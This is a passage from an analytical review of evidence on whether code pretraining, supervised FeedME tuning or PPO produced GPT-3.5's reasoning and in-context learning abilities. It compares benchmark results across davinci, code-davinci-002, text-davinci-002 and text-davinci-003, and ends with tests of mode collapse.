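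The argument by elimination also works only if code and instruction tuning were the only important differences between the older and newer models, and they were not. code-davinci-002 was also trained on newer text and probably came from a new training run, either of which could have improved reasoning without any code. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a reader's summary of the essay, includes a note that code-davinci-002 was very probably not built from the original davinci.

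### Tracking what is in a box

The most informative experiment on OpenAI's own models tests entity tracking, the ability to follow how things change through a text. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) gave models a description of what seven boxes contained, followed by up to 12 operations that each put objects into a box, removed them or moved them to another box. The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Box 3 contains". An answer counted as correct only if it listed every object in the box and no others.

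Earlier research had shown that tests of this kind can easily mislead. Researchers trained a classifier to read the state of beakers of colored liquid from a language model's internal representations, and the classifier was right about 75% of the time. Kim and Schuster found that 87.6% of the cases needed no real tracking, because the beaker had not changed or had ended up empty. On the rest, the classifier was right 3.1% of the time. Kim and Schuster therefore separated their own results by the number of operations that had affected the box, and compared the models with a baseline that guessed among objects mentioned together with that box.

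davinci mostly repeated the initial contents, even when they had changed. text-davinci-003 consistently beat the baseline, and was still right in more than 25% of cases after seven changes to the same box. It did only slightly worse when the two examples in the prompt used different objects and different wording from the test, so it was not just copying a pattern.

These two models differ in both their base and their tuning. Kim and Schuster tested four more models to separate the effects of base and tuning, giving the following arrangement.

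| Base model | No tuning | Demonstrations only | FeedME | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | davinci | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-001 | none |
| code-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | code-davinci-002 | none | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |

The results are good evidence that the ability came from pretraining rather than from tuning on human feedback. All the models in the bottom row, including the untuned code-davinci-002, did systematically better than those in the top row. If tuning had produced the ability, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-001 should have had it and code-davinci-002 should not.

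The result is much weaker evidence for code in particular. Every known difference between the two base models also separates the top row from the bottom row, so newer text or a better training run could have produced the same result. Kim and Schuster listed the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models as unknown and called code the core difference. They suggested that a model has to keep track of variables to predict correct code, which may teach it to keep track of objects too. They also allowed that the models might differ in some other skill the test requires, such as working out the meaning of a sentence from its parts.

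A model can learn this task without much code. Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5, a Google model pretrained mostly on text, on examples of the box task, and it reached near-perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. When they trained it on sequences of at most two operations, it still answered more than 45% of longer cases correctly. A network of the same design with random initial weights failed to learn the task, so T5's pretraining on text must have helped. But the fine-tuned T5 did much worse when the test was worded differently from the training examples, so it had not learned a fully general skill.

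### A comparison between two models with the same base

Another 2022 study, *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (Madaan, Zhou and colleagues), cannot test whether code pretraining gave the models their reasoning ability, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that it did. The researchers asked models to produce structured answers, such as a graph of the steps needed to serve a pie. They wrote the same graphs as Python classes for code-davinci-002 and as plain text for text-davinci-002 and the smaller text-curie-001. In the table, F1 combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found.

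| Task | code-davinci-002, Python | text-davinci-002, text | text-curie-001, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProScript: which steps depend on which (F1) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 10.6 |
| ProPara: where things are after each step of a process (F1) | 63.0 | 58.0 | 36.1 |
| ProScript: share of generated graphs with the right structure | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

code-davinci-002 did better on the first two tasks. On the third, where the model had to write the whole script, text-davinci-002 more often produced a graph with the same structure as the reference.

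OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, so both models had the same code pretraining, although Madaan and colleagues described text-davinci-002 as a GPT-3 model trained on natural language. The difference between their results therefore comes from the FeedME tuning, the format of the prompt or both. Text-curie-001, the other model in the comparison, dates from before OpenAI switched to a code-trained base, but it is also much smaller than davinci.

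The result is still useful for choosing a prompt, since it shows that code-davinci-002 could do well on everyday knowledge when it answered with a program. But *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) cited the ProPara result as support for the code hypothesis, on the grounds that a model pretrained on code had beaten models trained mainly on language. The confusion over the base of text-davinci-002 therefore affected the debates about both code and reinforcement learning.

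### Adding code to an existing model

Kim and colleagues tested whether training on code improves entity tracking, using open models, whose developers disclose more about their training. They gave the box task to pairs of models, and they describe the second model in each pair as the first with further training on code. The pairs were Llama 2 and Code Llama (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder (7 billion), and Gemma and CodeGemma (8 billion).

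The code versions of Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and of DeepSeek consistently did better than their non-code counterparts when at least one operation had affected the box. The gains were minor for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Gemma, and neither the code versions of these two models nor their counterparts beat the guessing baseline once a box had changed more than a couple of times. Kim and colleagues concluded that the benefit may depend on the size of the model and the amount of code. Code Llama's extra training ran for 500 billion tokens and DeepSeek-Coder's for 2 trillion.

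Any further training might help a model, whatever the data. The study lacked a fair control for Code Llama, which would be Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. It did include models with extra training on mathematics, which is also highly structured, and these improved little if at all. Llemma, a version of Code Llama with further training on mathematics, got 47.9% of the harder cases right at 34 billion parameters, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. This suggests that more training does not automatically improve entity tracking. But the mathematical datasets were smaller, in one case by a factor of about 100, so these models are not a substitute for the missing control.

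Comparing successive generations of a model is even less reliable. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) compares Llama models of the same size and reports that code made up about 5% of the training data for the first version, 8% for Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. GSM8K scores rose with the share of code, which the survey takes as confirmation that code greatly improves chain-of-thought ability. But Meta changed much else between these generations, including the amount of training data. The reported shares are also in doubt. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives 4.5% for Llama 2, which would mean the share of code did not increase between the first two versions.

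### Training from scratch with different amounts of code

A better test is to train new models that differ only in how much code is in their training data. Ma and colleagues came close to this in 2023. Their baseline was PanGu, a Chinese model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 100 GB of text. They trained a second model of the same size on 100 GB of similar text plus 50 GB of Python.

| Test | Text only, 2.6B | Text and code, 2.6B | Text only, 13B |
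|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (% correct) | 36.36 | 40.90 | 45.45 |
| JEC-QA, legal questions (% correct) | 27.00 | 28.70 | 27.00 |
| ScienceQA, science questions (% correct) | 45.93 | 46.06 | 45.18 |
| E-KAR, analogies (% correct) | 32.24 | 36.12 | 35.52 |
| DuReader, reading comprehension (F1) | 15.29 | 8.73 | not given |

The model with code did better on all four reasoning tests, but most of the gains are small. Every logic score in the paper matches, after rounding, a whole number of correct answers out of 22, so the gain in logic may come from a single question. The legal and science scores also depend very little on the quality of the model, since the text-only model did no better on those tests with five times as many parameters. Adding code cut the score on DuReader by almost half and slightly lowered the scores on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

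Ma and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought reasoning, but they supplied the reasoning in the input, so the test measures how well a model uses a chain of thought, not whether it can produce one. With the reasoning supplied, the code model's lead grew from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points on ScienceQA but shrank from 3.9 to 3.3 on E-KAR, so training on code did not clearly make the model better at using a chain of thought.

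The comparison was not fully controlled either. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) estimates that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only model on about 26.5 billion, so some of the gains might come from the additional training. The models also differed in some details of their architecture and optimizer settings, and in vocabulary size, which was about 130,000 tokens for the code model and 40,000 for the other.

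Later experiments kept the total amount of data fixed. Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each. Code made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the tokens. They measured reasoning with 11 benchmarks, which included question answering, completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to, and world knowledge with two sets of factual questions. The changes below are relative to the model without code, so a 3.4% gain would raise a score of 50 to 51.7.

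| Share of code | Reasoning in language | Knowledge of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | about the same as at lower shares | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Replacing a quarter of the text with code slightly improved the model's reasoning. Its knowledge fell because it had less text to learn facts from.

The order of training mattered more than the share of code. One model was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens of text with 10% code. It did 8.8% better on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, while a model trained on equal parts of code and text throughout did only 3.2% better. Aryabumi and colleagues found similar differences between these training recipes in models with 2.8 billion parameters.

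The quality of the code also had a large effect. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10% of the code from the web with synthetic Python problems whose solutions had been formally verified, reasoning in language improved by 9% in models trained only on code. If the kind of code matters this much, the share of code in a training mix is a poor predictor of its effect, and not knowing the quality of OpenAI's code is as important a gap as not knowing how much was used. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding by Havrilla and Iyer that models are sensitive to errors that accumulate through the worked solutions in their training data.

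### Separating the effect of more code from the effect of less text

When code replaces text, a lower score could mean that code is harmful or that the model needed the missing text. Petty and colleagues separated these possibilities with two sets of models, all with 374 million parameters. In one set, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while the share of code, m, rose from 0% to 90%. In the other, the amount of text stayed at 132 billion tokens and they added code on top, so that

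total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − m).

With 50% code, the total is 264 billion tokens. For each mixture, the researchers also trained a model on the same total number of tokens of text alone, a control that the comparison between Llama 2 and Code Llama lacked. They repeated the training five times for each mixture, starting from different random weights.

The clearest gains came on a task in which a model turns an English sentence into a logical formula. After fine-tuning, the model is tested on familiar words and phrases in new combinations. For example, a phrase like "on the mat" might be attached to the subject when all the fine-tuning examples had attached it to the object. On the harder cases in one version of this task, the fitted trend showed accuracy rising by about 15 percentage points as the share of code went from 0% to 100% of a fixed amount of pretraining data. Models with added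 code also did better than models with the same amount of added text.

Petty and colleagues found that models trained on more code were better at working out who did what to whom. The code had not merely taught the models to write well-formed formulas, because they were generally no better at balancing parentheses.

Training on code also improved accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. With the total amount of training data held fixed, accuracy peaked when code made up 40% to 50% of the data and tended to fall at higher percentages.

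The losses were mostly on tasks that depend on language or facts. Models with more code did worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, finding what several related words have in common, understanding indirect answers and answering general knowledge questions. On the active-to-passive task, they did worse than the text-only models even when both had seen at least 132 billion tokens of text, so seeing less text cannot be the whole explanation, though the extra text in the control models may have helped.

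One of the losses was on a reasoning task with questions about invented situations, such as whether the devil still has power over someone whose soul got lost in the post. Answering them requires understanding an odd story as well as making several inferences. Code seems to help most when the reasoning resembles manipulating symbols, which is a narrower benefit than the "complex reasoning" in the 2022 essay.

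Petty and colleagues found that training on code made scores more varied across a wide range of tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, and raised scores on the tasks that benefited most. In the results they reported in most detail, for multiple-choice tasks with the total amount of training data held fixed, the average effect was not statistically significant. Their later remark that code improves performance in aggregate is stronger than this result supports.

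The next table sets the four studies side by side.

| Study | Model size | Code | Main gains | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2.6 billion | about a third of the data | analogies, code questions; small gains elsewhere | reading comprehension |
| Kim and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | extra training on code, up to 2 trillion tokens | entity tracking, mostly in larger models | none tested outside entity tracking |
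| Aryabumi and colleagues | 470 million and 2.8 billion | 0% to 100% | reasoning in language, best at 25% in the fixed-share test | factual knowledge |
| Petty and colleagues | 374 million | 0% to 90%, or 0% to 50% added to the text | logical formulas, arithmetic | grammar, word meaning, factual knowledge |

### How much of the hypothesis survives

The evidence is against the strong claim that code is the source of step-by-step reasoning. text-davinci-001 could do some chain-of-thought reasoning, although its base model's training mix had no separate code corpus. In controlled experiments, adding code to the training data improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others, but did not make a new ability appear. When researchers varied only the share of code, general language reasoning improved by only a few percent.

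There is good support for the more modest claim that training on code improves arithmetic and tasks with a formal structure. On the logical formulas, code helped more than the same amount of extra text. It probably improves entity tracking in larger models too. In September 2025, *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* stated that recent work had increasingly demonstrated the benefit of code for reasoning, and cited several studies that attribute it to code's structured and verifiable nature.

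The experiments may also underestimate what code did for GPT-3.5. The models that researchers trained from scratch had at most 2.8 billion parameters, compared with davinci's 175 billion. Kim and colleagues saw the clearest gains from code in larger models. If chain-of-thought reasoning appears only at a large scale, experiments on small models cannot test whether code helps produce it. Petty and colleagues acknowledged this limit for abilities that need billions of parameters. None of the experiments above measured whether code makes a model better at writing out intermediate steps, the ability Fu wanted to explain.

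A direct test would compare how two large models answer problems like those in GSM8K using chain-of-thought. Both would be trained on the same text, but one would also get code and the other an equal amount of extra text. No such comparison is public for GPT-3.5. Results for code-davinci-002 show that much of the improvement over GPT-3 came before FeedME or PPO. Code is a plausible partial explanation, but the model also had newer data, a new training run and perhaps more computation, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects from that of code.

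## What supervised tuning and PPO each changed in measured ability

Much of the improvement over GPT-3 was already present in code-davinci-002, before OpenAI tuned it on human judgements. Comparing code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 shows the effect of supervised tuning with FeedME. The differences between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 reflect PPO, together with anything else OpenAI changed between March and November 2022. This second comparison is harder to interpret because text-davinci-003 may never have gone through FeedME.

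### The claim that tuning only unlocks abilities

In the December 2022 essay that popularized the code hypothesis, Fu also argued that instruction tuning, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, "unlocks" abilities the model already has from pretraining rather than adding new ones. Fu's main reason was that the tuning data is orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining data.

Fu also thought that tuning had made text-davinci-002 better at tasks without examples in the prompt (zero-shot) but worse at learning from examples (in-context learning). Fu considered this trade-off a side effect that OpenAI probably had not intended. text-davinci-003 then recovered some of the lost in-context learning and improved further at zero-shot tasks. Fu credited the recovery to mixing ordinary text prediction into the training, as in PPO-ptx, and the further improvement to RLHF. In Fu's account,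 ChatGPT had lost nearly all its in-context learning in exchange for the ability to keep track of a conversation.

The argument from the amount of data is weak, because a small amount of data can teach a model a narrow skill. For example, fine-tuning taught Kim and Schuster's T5 model to track the contents of boxes. The essay itself calls the ability to respond to instructions "a direct product of instruction tuning", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that all the abilities were present before instruction tuning.

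The claim is easier to test by adding examples to the prompt. If a base model already has an ability, the examples should bring it out, and a tuned model's lead should shrink or disappear. If the lead remains, tuning may have added something, or the examples may have been too few or badly chosen.

Ye and colleagues asked davinci whether 100 restaurant reviews were positive, negative or neutral about some aspect of the restaurant. Without examples in the prompt, only 13% of its outputs were usable answers and 10% were correct. With three examples, 99% were correct. On some other tests, davinci answered only if the prompt ended with the word "Answer". Removing that word from a test of whether one sentence follows from another cut the share of usable outputs from 86% to zero. A base model's score without examples therefore depends heavily on whether the prompt gets it to answer at all.

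### The main scores

The table below combines three sources. The first three rows come from *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023), a collection of reasoning scores. The figures for these models first appeared in two earlier papers, one by Chung and colleagues at Google and one of Fu's own. All the prompts contain examples with written reasoning, but the prompts may differ between tests. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* uses prompts with examples because prompts without them can make base models look weaker than they are.

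The rows from QQP to ACE 2005 come from Ye and colleagues, who averaged each score over three prompts. The last two rows come from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), which averaged over six prompts. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0 and ACE 2005, which use F1.

| Test | Examples in prompt | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
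|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions on 57 school and college subjects | yes, with reasoning | 64.5 | 60.0 | 64.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 23 sets of language and symbol problems | yes, with reasoning | 73.7 | 67.2 | 70.7 |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | yes, with reasoning | 66.6 | 55.4 | not given |
| QQP, whether two questions mean the same | none | 37.7 | 63.0 | 81.0 |
| QQP | three | 79.0 | 80.3 | 83.0 |
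| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | none | 48.4 | 52.6 | 64.3 |
| MNLI | three | 75.0 | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| WSJ, labeling parts of speech | none | 46.5 | 71.0 | 75.0 |
| WSJ | three | 85.7 | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension | none | 78.9 | 67.4 | 66.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | three | 91.5 | 84.8 | 88.9 |
| ACE 2005, finding names of people, places and so on | none | 25.1 | 35.5 | 36.9 |
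| ACE 2005 | three | 67.5 | 35.7 | 54.1 |
| Implied answers to questions | none | not given | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Implied answers to questions | five | not given | 79.6 | 79.7 |

Small differences in Ye and colleagues' rows mean little. Because OpenAI limited request rates, they tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 items per dataset, text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000, and text-davinci-003 on the whole dataset. A score of 75% on 100 items has a 95% margin of error of about ±8.5 points. The spreads they report measure variation between prompts and do not include this sampling error.

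### From code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-002

Ye and colleagues' full results, on 21 datasets across nine kinds of task, support the trade-off Fu described. Text-davinci-002 scored higher than code-davinci-002 on 12 of the 21 datasets when given no examples, but on only 5 when given three. This count uses each dataset in its original form and treats the one dataset where text-davinci-002 failed to give usable answers as a loss.

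QQP is the clearest example of an ability that appeared only with the right prompt. The task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and code-davinci-002 got only 37.7% right without examples, which is worse than chance. This suggests that the model misread the task or favored one of the two labels. With three examples, its score rose by 41 points to match that of text-davinci-002, so tuning had made the ability easier to prompt for without measurably improving it.

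In several tests with examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 did clearly worse than its base model, code-davinci-002. It scored 4.5 points lower on MMLU, 6.5 lower on BIG-Bench Hard and 11.2 lower on GSM8K. The largest loss in the table is on ACE 2005, where three examples raised code-davinci-002's score from 25.1 to 67.5 but left text-davinci-002's almost unchanged. The resulting 32-point gap is much too large to be due to the small sample.

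Examples could make text-davinci-002 worse. On SQuAD 1.1, another reading comprehension test, one example lowered its F1 from about 78 to 59, and the result varied greatly between prompts. With three examples, its F1 rose to 83. The base model improved with one example and hardly changed with three.

The older pair of models shows a similar pattern. text-davinci-001 outscored its base model, davinci, on 14 of the 21 datasets when the prompt contained no examples, but on only 8 when it contained three. This comparison is rougher because Ye and colleagues used three prompts for every model except davinci and scored davinci's unusable outputs as wrong. Still, finding this reversal with a different base model makes it less likely that the text-davinci-002 result is due to random sampling variation.

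### Where examples did not close the gap

Ruis and colleagues tested whether models understand implied answers, an ability that examples in the prompt only partly brought out in a base model. They used 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no without saying so. If someone asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and the answer is "I have to work", the implied answer is no. A model got an item right if it assigned a higher probability to the text ending in the correct word, "yes" or "no", than to the same text ending in the other. People averaged 86.2%.

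With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 57.7% and text-davinci-001 scored 72.3%. The gap shrank from 14.6 points to 7.0 with one example and 5.8 with five. The scoring compares only "yes" and "no", so the gap cannot come from GPT-3 rambling or failing to answer. Tuning may have added some skill at working out what a speaker means, but GPT-3 was still improving at five examples, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap further.

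Ruis and colleagues concluded that the kind of supervised data matters. They put OpenAI's models in a group whose tuning data had a separate instruction for each example, and models such as Google's Flan-T5 in a group whose data had one instruction for each dataset. Flan-T5 scored only 60.8% with no examples in the prompt. But the two groups also differ in size and base model, and Ruis and colleagues noted that OpenAI had not published its exact method. Their main results also leave out code-davinci-002, so they cannot show how much of text-davinci-002's score was due to FeedME.

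Despite the trade-off, text-davinci-002 could still learn from examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models examples with reversed labels, such as a favorable film review labeled "negative". They scored the answers against the correct labels, so a model that ignores the examples keeps its high score, while one that follows them falls below 50%.

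text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with every label reversed, so it usually followed the examples even though they contradicted what the words mean. davinci and the smaller GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. Jerry Wei and colleagues took the ability to override the usual meanings as a product of scale, and counted davinci among the "small" models because it behaved like them. But davinci has 175 billion parameters, and text-davinci-002 has a different base model. The new pretraining may explain the difference as well as size does.

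### From text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003

PPO, the next step, improved scores both with and without examples in the prompt. In Ye and colleagues' results, text-davinci-003 scored higher than text-davinci-002 on 14 of the 21 datasets without examples and on 16 with three examples. It scored higher than the base model, code-davinci-002, on 16 datasets without examples and on 10 with three. With examples, text-davinci-003 was therefore roughly level with the base model, which had usually outscored text-davinci-002.

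Few-shot benchmark results show the same pattern. text-davinci-003 matched code-davinci-002 on MMLU and closed about half of the gap between text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 on BIG-Bench Hard. On the test of implied answers, however, the two text models scored nearly the same, with or without examples.

Ye and colleagues gave a less favorable summary, writing that text-davinci-003 was comparable to text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same. Their own figures do not fit this well. When prompted without examples, text-davinci-003 gained 18 points on QQP, one of the two datasets for judging sameness of meaning, and about 12 on MNLI. It lost about 3 points on MRPC, the other sameness dataset, and about half a point on film reviews.

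The summary fits better for prompts with examples, where the gains on QQP and MNLI shrink to about 2 or 3 points. Users of the earlier model could therefore get most of text-davinci-003's gains on these tests by supplying examples. One exception is OntoNote4NER, a Chinese dataset for finding names, where text-davinci-003 scored 51.0 with three examples and both earlier models scored about 34. PPO may have contributed to this gain, but newer tuning data with more Chinese text could have had the same effect.

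However, text-davinci-003 at first appeared worse at reading comprehension than text-davinci-002. On SQuAD 1.1 without examples, its F1 was 11 points lower, and the share of its answers that matched the reference exactly was 22 points lower, at 43%. With three examples, exact matches rose to 78%, slightly above text-davinci-002. A model that understands the passage but answers in a full sentence loses points on both measures, especially on exact matches. Ye and colleagues explained gpt-3.5-turbo's similar scores this way, and the explanation probably applies here too.

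These results support Fu's description of text-davinci-003, but "recovered" may be the wrong word. If OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 from code-davinci-002, the model may never have lost the in-context learning that FeedME weakened. Its scores would then show that its own tuning weakened this ability less than FeedME did. Fu also supposed that OpenAI had mixed ordinary text prediction into the training of text-davinci-003, but OpenAI never confirmed this.

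Neither stage made the models much harder to mislead. Ye and colleagues tested them with TextFlint, a toolkit that produces altered versions of standard tests, and on most tasks found no significant improvement in robustness from one model to the next. When TextFlint added sentences to the MNLI items, the scores with no examples in the prompt fell to 37% for code-davinci-002, 36% for text-davinci-002 and 34% for text-davinci-003. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, and text-davinci-003 lost the lead it had on the original items.

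Fu and Ou's group took it as a strong sign that RLHF works that all the models at the top of their table, except PaLM 2, had gone through it. But those models also had different, mostly undisclosed base models. Where the base is known, their table shows a smaller effect. code-davinci-002, which has no RLHF, beat text-davinci-003 on BIG-Bench Hard and tied with it on MMLU.

### Scale AI's comparison and users' reports

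*How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, an article by the data-labeling company Scale AI, compares text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on practical tasks. Scale AI had a stake in the result because it supplied OpenAI with the human feedback used to train text-davinci-003, as it disclosed in the article, and because it ran the tests on Spellbook, its own product for building applications on language models.

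In the first test, the models classified 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%. The difference is 11 reviews and could be due to chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002's, and about as high as text-davinci-002's with examples. Adding examples made text-davinci-003 slightly worse.

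This is the same pattern as on QQP. Scale AI's interest in a good result for text-davinci-003 makes the comparison without examples less trustworthy, but hardly explains why the company reported that the older model did better with examples.

text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 also differed in style and length. text-davinci-003 could write rhyming verse, which text-davinci-002 largely failed to do, and it came closer to iambic pentameter when asked for it. Scale AI had both models summarize the introductions of 60 Wikipedia articles, and text-davinci-003's outputs were about 65% longer. When the prompt asked for a single sentence, text-davinci-003 used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002.

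Scale AI's own workers also judged 100 explanations of the models' classifications and preferred text-davinci-003's about 75% of the time, even though only text-davinci-002 had an example to follow. This result is harder to interpret than the accuracy figures because people may prefer a longer explanation whether or not it is more accurate, and Scale AI did not control for length.

Developers noticed similar changes in the week of the release. In the OpenAI forum thread *Let's discuss our experiences transitioning from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003*, one user reported that the new model could write a story with a set number of paragraphs and a proper ending, where text-davinci-002 had produced only a few sentences. Another user's prompt described a chat character with a job, an age and hobbies. text-davinci-002 usually gave a natural reply, but text-davinci-003 recited the character's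 whole background when asked only for a name. Asking for short answers fixed the problem. A third user found that French texts began well and then became scrambled.

These are anecdotes, but they show why benchmark scores and users' impressions could differ. Users saw some of the largest improvements in rhyme, plot and keeping to a requested length, which none of the tests in the table measures.

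### Does the second step show that RLHF raises capability?

In a January 2023 LessWrong debate about how much RLHF had contributed to the sudden interest in chatbots, one user suggested that comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 should, in principle, show most clearly what RLHF adds to a model's capabilities. The user warned that OpenAI might have improved text-davinci-003 by other methods too. OpenAI also cautioned that models with the same training method might have been trained on different data, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

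A participant who had worked with the API on most days for about a year saw a jump in quality between davinci and text-davinci-002, but a much less clear improvement from there to text-davinci-003. Another agreed, saying that davinci users had to set up a context in which the wanted text was a plausible continuation, and that the model soon began to repeat itself, whereas text-davinci-002 would usually at least try to follow instructions.

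As a third participant pointed out, davinci was not text-davinci-002's base model. The jump these users described therefore combines a new base model with FeedME. Ye and colleagues' scores give an idea of how much each contributed:

| Test | Examples in prompt | davinci | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | none | 30.0 | 48.4 | 52.6 |
| MNLI | three | 34.0 | 75.0 | 70.3 |
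| WSJ | none | 0.0 | 46.5 | 71.0 |
| WSJ | three | 47.1 | 85.7 | 79.5 |

With three examples in the prompt, the new base model accounts for the whole improvement, and FeedME slightly reduces it. Without examples, FeedME also contributes to the improvement, especially on WSJ. A user who gave the models only instructions would have seen both effects together and could not have separated them.

The participants also disagreed about what had caused the excitement. One thought that most of the progress had come with the models available since March 2022, so the cause had to be ChatGPT's free and convenient interface. Another replied that text-davinci-003 had come out only days before ChatGPT, so both models should be compared with text-davinci-002. On this view, better training could still explain the excitement, because hardly anyone had used text-davinci-003 before ChatGPT appeared.

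Whether PPO raised capability depends partly on what "capability" means. The evidence that it raised the best performance a model can reach with a well-made prompt is weak, because text-davinci-003 was no better than code-davinci-002 on MMLU and worse on BIG-Bench Hard. But when asked without examples, text-davinci-003 did much better than text-davinci-002 on several tasks. Most people who tried ChatGPT presumably asked this way, so they would have noticed this improvement.

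Even that improvement may not have come from PPO. OpenAI had eight more months to collect prompts and ratings for text-davinci-003, and a supervised model trained on the same newer data might have improved as much. OpenAI never released such a model, so the scores don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

### Tuning on a known base model

Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner test of supervised tuning, because Flan-PaLM differs from PaLM only in its instruction tuning. This tuning raised scores when the prompt included examples, whereas FeedME lowered them. For the versions with 540 billion parameters, *Chain-of-Thought Hub* lists an increase from 62.9 to 70.9 on MMLU and from 62.0 to 66.3 on BIG-Bench Hard.

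Supervised tuning therefore does not have to make a model worse at using examples. One likely reason for the difference is that Google's tuning data included prompts with examples, which trained Flan-PaLM to use them. OpenAI did not disclose how many FeedME prompts included examples. If few did, text-davinci-002's losses may be due more to the choice of data than to the training method.

Jerry Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM in more detail and found that tuning made the model better at learning arbitrary labels from examples but worse at following examples that contradicted the labels' usual meanings. In one test, they replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", so that a model could learn the task only from the examples. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, and the smallest version gained 9.6%. In another test, they reversed the labels in the examples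 but scored answers against the original labels, so accuracy below the level of guessing meant that a model often followed the examples. PaLM's accuracy fell to as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below the level of guessing.

The tuned model had become better at learning an arbitrary rule but less likely to abandon a word's ordinary meaning. In-context learning therefore includes at least two skills, and Fu's claim of a general loss oversimplifies the change in Flan-PaLM. Jerry Wei and colleagues did not make the same comparison for OpenAI's models because they could not tell whether the tuned and untuned ones shared a base. However, OpenAI's model index had by then named code-davinci-002 as the base of text-davinci-002, and the Wei study included both.

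A further experiment suggests that the weakened skill can return. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes extra training that makes a model treat the labels in its prompt as arbitrary symbols. Instruction-tuned models hardly ever followed reversed labels before this training, but did so about half the time or slightly more afterwards. The training included no reversed labels, so the models cannot have learned that task directly, which fits the idea that tuning had suppressed an ability without erasing it. But half the time is no better than guessing, so the experiment shows a partial return at most.

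## Which training stage causes mode collapse? Tests from 2023 to 2026

text-davinci-002's narrow answers came from supervised tuning, which may have copied them from earlier PPO models. Nobody yet knew whether PPO would have made the answers narrower still. text-davinci-003 gave researchers a PPO model to compare, and open models later let them measure variety after each stage of training.

### The March 2023 test of text-davinci-003

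In March 2023, a researcher at Conjecture reran several of janus's prompts on text-davinci-003 and published the results on LessWrong as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. On the prompt where text-davinci-002 had strongly favored 97, text-davinci-003 showed no such preference.

The researcher also compared the next-token entropy of code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on four prompts. Two were janus's requests for a random integer, and the other two imitated a Python session and a Unix shell about to print a random number. The base model, code-davinci-002, did not consistently have the highest entropy. It had the lowest on a fifth prompt, which asked for a number chosen uniformly at random. However, text-davinci-002 apparently did not answer that prompt with a number from 0 to 100, which weakens the comparison.

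The API did not return the probability of every token, so the entropies were uncertain. Suppose the five numbers it returned account for 60% of the probability. If a single number has the other 40%, the entropy is 2.6 bits lower than if the remaining 96 numbers share it equally. With that much uncertainty, only large differences between models would be detectable.

The first version of the post used davinci as the base model, as most of janus's comparisons had. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the researcher added code-davinci-002. The conclusions changed little, except that the base model no longer had by far the lowest entropy on any prompt.

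The post also questions janus's greentext result. When the researcher gave davinci most of the story about LaMDA's lawyer, a character left in six of ten continuations, and three others repeated endlessly. Leaving may therefore be an ordinary way for this story to end. But the researcher sampled at temperature 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive, and davinci was the wrong base model to use.

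The researcher also concluded that the KL penalty should limit a PPO model's loss of entropy, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. Because text-davinci-003 showed little mode collapse, the researcher inferred that text-davinci-002's collapse was unlikely to have come from training on samples from PPO models. This inference is weak because text-davinci-002 cannot have learned from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released eight months later, and earlier PPO models may have behaved differently.

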